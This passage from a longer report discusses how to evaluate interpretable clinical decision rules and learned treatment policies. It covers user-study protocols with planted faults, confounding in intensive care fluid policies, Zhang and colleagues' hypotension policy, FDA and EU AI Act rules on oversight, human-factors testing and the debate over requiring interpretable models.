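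A standard correction uses ρ, the correlation between answers from the same person. It is 0 if one clinician's answers resemble each other no more than answers from different clinicians do, and 1 if a clinician always gives the same answer. When k clinicians give m answers each, the answers are worth about

k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 60 answers from six clinicians are worth 60 / 3.7, or about 16. With no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 18%, not 5%.

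Each additional case per clinician adds less information. At the same ρ, even a thousand answers from one clinician would give only slightly more information than three independent answers. We also could not estimate ρ from one clinician's answers, because that requires comparing them with other clinicians' answers.

The correction also matters in large studies. Ud Din and colleagues mention an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 30 decisions each, 2,760 in total. If ρ were only 0.1, those decisions would provide about as much information as 708 independent ones.

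Repeated answers from the same clinician show how that person responds to different patients, and let researchers compare their decisions with and without advice. But researchers must treat the clinician as the unit of analysis, for example by calculating one score per person before comparing formats. If several clinicians judge the same patients, researchers must also allow for some patients being harder to judge than others.

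### A protocol for one treatment rule

Suppose researchers have learned a rule for choosing between two drugs and want to know whether specialists can use it. They could compare it with a decision tree in eight steps.

1. Fix the analysis. Before inviting anyone, the researchers publish the main question, the number of participants and the calculation they will use. If they instead tried ten unrelated measures and reported whichever came out significant, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one false effect.

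2. Recruit relevant specialists. They invite clinicians who make this treatment decision themselves, preferably people they do not know, and record how many decline. They also record experience. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found conflicting results on whether experienced clinicians perform better with explained AI, and recommend reporting each experience group separately.

3. Use neutral labels and a random order. The two formats become "A" and "B", with equally long instructions and one worked patient each. A computer decides which comes first. The formats should display different rules of similar size, because a clinician who has learned a rule from the tree could answer questions about the other format from memory. The computer also decides which rule appears in which format.

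4. Ask for ratings and a forecast. Clinicians rate how clear each format is and guess how many of eight questions they will answer correctly. The forecast makes it possible to measure overconfidence.

5. Test understanding, then ask for the ratings again. For each format, clinicians answer five forward prediction questions, two counterfactual questions and one question about what happens as a measurement rises. The patients should include some close to the rule's limits, and each drug should be the right answer about half the time. If all eight questions had two options, someone guessing would get at least seven right only 3.5% of the time. The second rating shows whether confidence survives the test.

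6. Plant a fault in the printed rule. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, receive a version with one medical error, such as a line that recommends a drug for patients with impaired kidneys when it should exclude them. The others receive the unaltered version. Everyone marks anything they would question before using the rule. The unaltered version shows how often clinicians object to that line anyway. An independent specialist should confirm beforehand that the planted error is one and that the original line is sound.

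7. Record decisions with right and wrong advice. Clinicians choose a drug for each patient alone, then see the recommendation and choose again. Independent experts decide beforehand which drugs are acceptable. The wrong recommendations appear in random positions, unlike those in Pavia, which all came last. Some should be subtle and others obvious. The researchers count harmful changes as well as helpful ones, and tell participants at the end which advice was wrong.

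8. Publish every answer, as Tschernutter and colleagues did, so that readers can check the conclusions.

A question about trust cannot replace Step 7. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on an AI. Researchers therefore have to give clinicians wrong advice to find out how they respond to it.

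### What a methods paper can afford

The figures below are rough estimates for an online study:

| Step | Time per clinician | Main cost to the researchers | Affordable for a methods paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed analysis | None | About a day | Yes |
| Relevant specialists | A few minutes | Several weeks of invitations, possibly payment | Yes, for about 12 |
| Neutral labels and random order | None | A few hours | Yes |
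| Ratings and forecast | 5 minutes | Very little | Yes |
| Test of understanding | 15–20 minutes | One or two days to write and try out | Yes |
| Planted fault | 5 minutes | About a day, plus a specialist's help | Yes, as a small test |
| Decisions with right and wrong advice | 30–60 minutes | A panel of experts and dozens or hundreds of participants | Usually not |
| Published answers | None | A few hours to remove identifying details | Yes |

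Without the treatment decisions, the study would take each specialist about half an hour. Twelve specialists would spend about six hours in total, whereas the ten practitioners in the HIV survey spent less than one hour between them. Some specialists would refuse. More than a third of those who started the 48-minute survey on ward alarms did not finish it.

Twelve specialists would be enough to reveal a serious problem with the format. If all 12 answered a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of specialists who would do so would have a lower limit of 74%. The comparison using the planted fault would give a clear result only if the difference between groups were large. With six people in each group, the difference would be significant if five objected to the faulty line and none to the original (p = .015), but not if five objected to the faulty line and one to the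 original (p = .08).

Measuring how clinicians decide when given wrong advice usually requires a separate study. Recruitment need not be expensive. The gift cards in the antidepressant experiment cost $4,400 in total, although some participants may have answered carelessly. Detecting a difference between explanations can take more people than the 457 in the chest X-ray experiment. The study may also need an ethics review. *POETREE* reports that its anonymous survey did not need one, but a committee might reasonably want to examine a study that deliberately gives clinicians bad advice.

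Ud Din and colleagues suggest matching the evaluation to the stage of development. Ratings may be enough while developers are working out what clinicians need, but controlled tests of decisions are necessary before clinicians start using a system. A paper that introduces an algorithm can therefore reasonably leave out step 7, as long as it makes no claim that the rule is safe or improves decisions.

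When researchers cannot find even 12 specialists, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend interviewing a few people in depth instead of calculating statistics from a handful of ratings. Researchers can, for example, ask five clinicians to think aloud while applying a rule. If a fault in the display would confuse 30% of clinicians, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will encounter it, and the researchers can correct it before anyone else sees the rule.

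## From a clinician's rating to safe use

Developers who report that clinicians found a rule interpretable usually hope that hospitals will use it. Whether hospitals can do so safely depends on five further claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a user study provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the rule | Questions with right answers, including some about how the rule treats different patients | Yes |
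| They notice its faults | A rule with planted faults and a sound version for comparison | Yes, for faults like the planted ones |
| They override it when it is wrong | Decisions with right advice, wrong advice and no advice | Partly, because clinicians may behave differently at work |
| It is right often enough | Outcomes of new patients, preferably from a randomised trial | No |
| Patients do better | A trial of care with and without the rule | No |

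A rule's effect on patients depends on both its errors and how clinicians respond to them. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the rule's recommendation is better than the doctor's own choice for 150, worse for 50 and equally good for the rest. If doctors follow 40% of the better recommendations and 80% of the worse ones, 60 patients gain and 40 lose. If the rule were worse for 100 patients instead of 50, 80 would lose, and the hospital would do better without it if gains and losses were of similar size. A user study can estimate how often doctors follow better and worse recommendations, but estimating how many recommendations are better or worse takes evidence about patients' outcomes.

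In the antidepressant experiment, the gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice cancelled out, because correct advice was twice as common but made only about half as much difference.

A system can also help clinicians who don't fully understand it, as the AI did in the sore-throat study. Understanding may matter more after a successful trial, when someone has to notice that a new drug or a different mix of patients has made the rule out of date.

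### How a readable rule can do harm

Suppose that 200 patients with low blood pressure look identical in the records. At the bedside, half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, but nobody writes this down. Extra fluid lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for everyone, and doctors give it mostly to the patients with mottled skin:

| Patients | Risk of death without extra fluid | Risk of death with it | Number who received it |
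|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 60% | 50% | 90 of 100 |
| Normal skin | 20% | 10% | 10 of 100 |

Of the 100 patients who received the fluid, 46 died, compared with 24 of the 100 who did not. A program given only these totals will learn the rule "IF blood pressure is low, THEN no extra fluid". It will estimate that the rule reduces the death rate from 35% to 24%. But if doctors follow the rule for everyone, the death rate will rise to 40%.

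Any clinician could understand this rule and answer every forward prediction question about it. The effective sample size would be a respectable 100, because half the patients received the recommended treatment and all of them have the same weight. Clinicians might not find the rule implausible, since many already suspect that intensive care patients get too much fluid.

Matsson (2025) argues in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that interpretability can still help people consider whether the records leave something out. A doctor who reads the fluid rule can see that it doesn't take the skin into account and may remember that colleagues do. But this works only if the doctor thinks of a factor that the rule leaves out.

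A rule can also be wrong because few past patients resembled the ones it covers. If three of ten such patients died, the exact 95% interval for the true death rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A line of the rule looks the same in print whether it is based on ten patients or ten thousand. The problem grows as a policy moves away from existing practice.

### Clinicians inspect a policy for low blood pressure

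Clinicians can look for such problems before anyone uses a policy. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy designed for this kind of inspection. For intensive care patients with low blood pressure, the policy recommends fluids, vasopressors, both or neither, but it does not recommend doses.

The program does not make a recommendation for every hour of a patient's stay. It looks for situations in which doctors treated similar patients differently, which Zhang and colleagues call decision regions. To find them, it first learns how much each measurement matters when comparing two patients, x and x′, and calculates their similarity as

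k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²).

Here w holds the weight of each measurement, and ⊙ multiplies each measurement by its weight. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and two patients count as neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95. A treatment is an option for a patient only if at least 20 neighbours received it. The program then groups the patients who have more than one option. If the average of any measurement differs too much between patients in a group who received different treatments, the program splits the group, which helps to prevent unfair comparisons. It can compare only measurements in the records, so it would not have separated the patients with mottled skin.

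Zhang and colleagues reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 decision regions. They learned three policies, one to raise blood pressure, one to lower the estimated probability of death, and one to increase survival. All three policies and the doctors' usual practice fit in one figure.

On past records, all three policies scored better than the doctors. Their effective sample sizes ranged from 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for existing practice and only 1.6 for random sepsis doses. The policies' sample sizes were this high because they choose only among treatments that doctors often gave. Zhang and colleagues still warn that promising estimates do not guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe. They treat such estimates as a reason to inspect the policy.

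The inspection raised questions about several regions:

| Region | Patients | What doctors did | What the policies recommended | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slightly low pressure, little else of concern | Usually gave vasopressors, with or without fluids | No treatment (two of three policies) | Doctors may be reacting to the pressure alone, so holding back may be reasonable |
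| 6 | Much fluid and vasopressor already, high oxygen needs | Vasopressors, with or without fluids | Both | Doctors may fear that more fluid will enter the lungs |
| 7 | High vasopressor doses already | More often vasopressors alone | Both | The policy may give too little weight to earlier doses |
| 17 and 18 | The lowest pressures | Divided between the options | No treatment (two of three policies) | These patients often die whatever doctors do, so the program found little benefit in treating them |

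The most troubling advice is for regions 17 and 18, because a hospital that followed it automatically would have given some of its sickest patients neither fluids nor vasopressors. Clinicians had only 19 regions to read, so they could find this advice and question it before it affected anyone. If the advice had come from a neural network that used 123 measurements, they might have found it only by testing the network on a similar patient.

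Clinicians' comments also changed the policy during development. Zhang and colleagues added measurements that clinicians considered important and limited the policy to patients with a mean blood pressure below 65 mm Hg. The policy's estimated advantage over existing practice then grew from 0.15 to 0.37 on the researchers' scale. This is encouraging, but the estimate comes from the same kind of records, so hidden confounding could affect it too.

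Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients to learn why their doctors had departed from the policy, but the notes did not establish whether the doctors or the policy was right. They contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular treatments. A doctor may have withheld fluid because of something visible at the bedside or out of habit, and the notes do not show which. The researchers acknowledge that some regions may well have unmeasured confounders, and they propose the recommendations as topics for further research, not as treatment advice.

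Nobody planted faults in the policy either, so the number of faults the clinicians missed is unknown. They could have missed one in Region 2, for example, because withholding treatment there looks sensible and, as Zhang and colleagues note, fits a growing preference for less treatment in intensive care. Clinicians would have accepted the invented fluid rule for the same reason.

### Independent review in US law

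In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps to determine whether the software is legally a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
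3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that they describe the data and the results of clinical studies, and tell the professional if any of the patient's information is missing or unexpected.

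A readable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The recommendations apply however complex the software is, and they mention AI among the acceptable methods. Two of the FDA's examples show what matters instead. Both are programs that rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies:

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs identified | Yes | Yes |
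| Full study reports available | Yes | No |
| Studies closest to the patient identified | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drug labels shown | Yes | No |
| Meets the fourth criterion | Yes | No |

The HIV rule, as emailed to the ten practitioners, would probably have fallen short as well. Its logic was complete, but the email included no results from separate patients and no warning about where the trial had few patients. The rule also names a single treatment, and the FDA generally considers software that does this a device. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

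Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers it unlikely that a professional would have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, increases when they have to act quickly. It gives sepsis alarms as an example of a device, so a learned policy that recommends hourly doses in sepsis would almost certainly be one too, however readable it was.

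The FDA does not routinely ask developers to measure clinicians' understanding. It says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but doesn't specify the questions or a pass mark. Software that meets all four criteria is not subject to the FDA's requirements for devices, partly because clinicians are supposed to judge its recommendations for themselves, but developers don't always have to show that clinicians can do this.

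### The EU's AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions.

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations and, where applicable, features that help to explain its output.

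Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it safely.

This list covers most of what a good user study would test, but neither article requires test scores. The articles require developers to make understanding and oversight possible, without specifying how to show that doctors actually understand the system or reject its bad advice. Technical standards may eventually specify how.

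Neither article applies to medical devices yet, partly because of the delay in preparing those standards. The Act's rules were all due to apply by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act. The new date for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as those for medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and to the European Parliament's summary.

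The amendment also relaxed a duty on training. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

AI medical devices may yet be exempted from Articles 13 and 14. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed keeping them under the Act but exempting them from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission would keep the power to introduce specific requirements later. The July amendment did not include this exemption. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the EU's member states insisted on applying the Act and the device laws side by side.

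The proposal is part of a wider reform of the device laws that was still pending in late November 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported then that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Even without the reform, the July amendment lets the Commission limit individual requirements of the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection.

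### Human-factors testing of devices

Rules on the usability of medical devices come closer to requiring manufacturers to measure users' understanding. Human-factors testing examines whether people can use a device without dangerous mistakes. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Representative users then carry out these tasks in realistic conditions, with the training they would normally receive.

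Researchers watch users for mistakes and ask them afterwards what caused them. If users need certain knowledge to be safe, such as which patients should not receive a treatment, researchers test it with questions. Users' opinions can help explain a mistake, but a high satisfaction rating does not make up for it.

The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as doctors and nurses, which is enough to find common problems. But if none of the 15 makes a particular mistake, its true rate could still be as high as 18%, by the formula given earlier for tests with no failures.

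In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use, taking into account users' knowledge, experience and training. Many manufacturers follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, which also includes a final evaluation with users.

How much such testing reveals about a treatment rule depends on which tasks the manufacturer counts as critical. Doctors may easily pass a test of entering a patient's measurements and reading the recommendation without ever questioning the advice. To test whether doctors recognise recommendations that would harm the patient, the manufacturer has to include some harmful recommendations, as in the simulated sepsis ward.

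### Evidence from real patients

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the stage when clinicians first use an AI system on a small number of real patients. It lists 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones that researchers should report. They include:

- who the users were and how the researchers recruited and trained them
- how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds
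- errors, malfunctions and risks to patients
- how usable the system was and how users' performance changed with experience.

A study that followed the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline would give a hospital much of the information that the ratings surveys left out. But the guideline sets no standard of performance, so researchers could follow it in full and still report that a system was dangerous.

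The item about whether clinicians changed their minds mattered in the emergency department trial that Ud Din and colleagues describe, where an accurate AI did not change 45 physicians' diagnoses. A test of the AI alone would have looked like a success. The physicians may already have been right, leaving little for the AI to improve, or they may have ignored useful corrections. To tell which, researchers need to know how accurate the physicians were without the AI and what they did when it disagreed with them.

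Research on insulin has progressed to a randomised trial. Ying and colleagues, writing in JAMA Network Open in 2025, compared insulin doses from an AI system with doses chosen by senior physicians for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients given the AI system's doses spent about as much time in the target range for blood glucose as those given the physicians' doses, and the trial met its criterion for showing that the system was no worse.

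Measuring patients' blood glucose during a hospital stay tests how well the doses work, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the system. But it does not show whether doctors would catch a bad dose, and it is only an indirect guide to later complications.

### Should interpretability be a requirement?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that important decisions should rely on models that people can read. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards, because the explanation must be wrong for some cases. If the explanation always matched the black box, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box.

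She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that some US courts use. Similarly, constraining the dementia lists to make medical sense did not make them less accurate.

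Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021 that it is a "false hope" that current methods can explain individual decisions well enough to reassure doctors or patients. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model's output, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there mattered, and people tend to assume it was a sensible one. They prefer thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, and regard explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

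Both sides distrust post-hoc explanations, so they disagree mainly about models that people can read directly. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that readable models can mislead people too, and cite the apartment experiment as evidence.

The pneumonia case supports Rudin's view. Researchers found the danger by reading a rule. Validation at another hospital might well have missed it, because doctors there would probably also have treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A trial could have revealed it, but only after the network had put some patients at risk.

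Both proposals are harder to carry out for treatment rules. Rudin's requirement applies when a readable model performs as well as a black box, and Ghassemi and colleagues want proof of performance before use. Researchers can check a diagnostic model's answers against patients' actual diseases, but past records give only an estimate of how well a treatment policy would perform. With an effective sample of a few dozen patients, researchers could neither show that two policies perform equally well nor validate one of them. If the records also leave out something that influenced doctors' choices, as in the fluid example, adding more records of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but still wrong.
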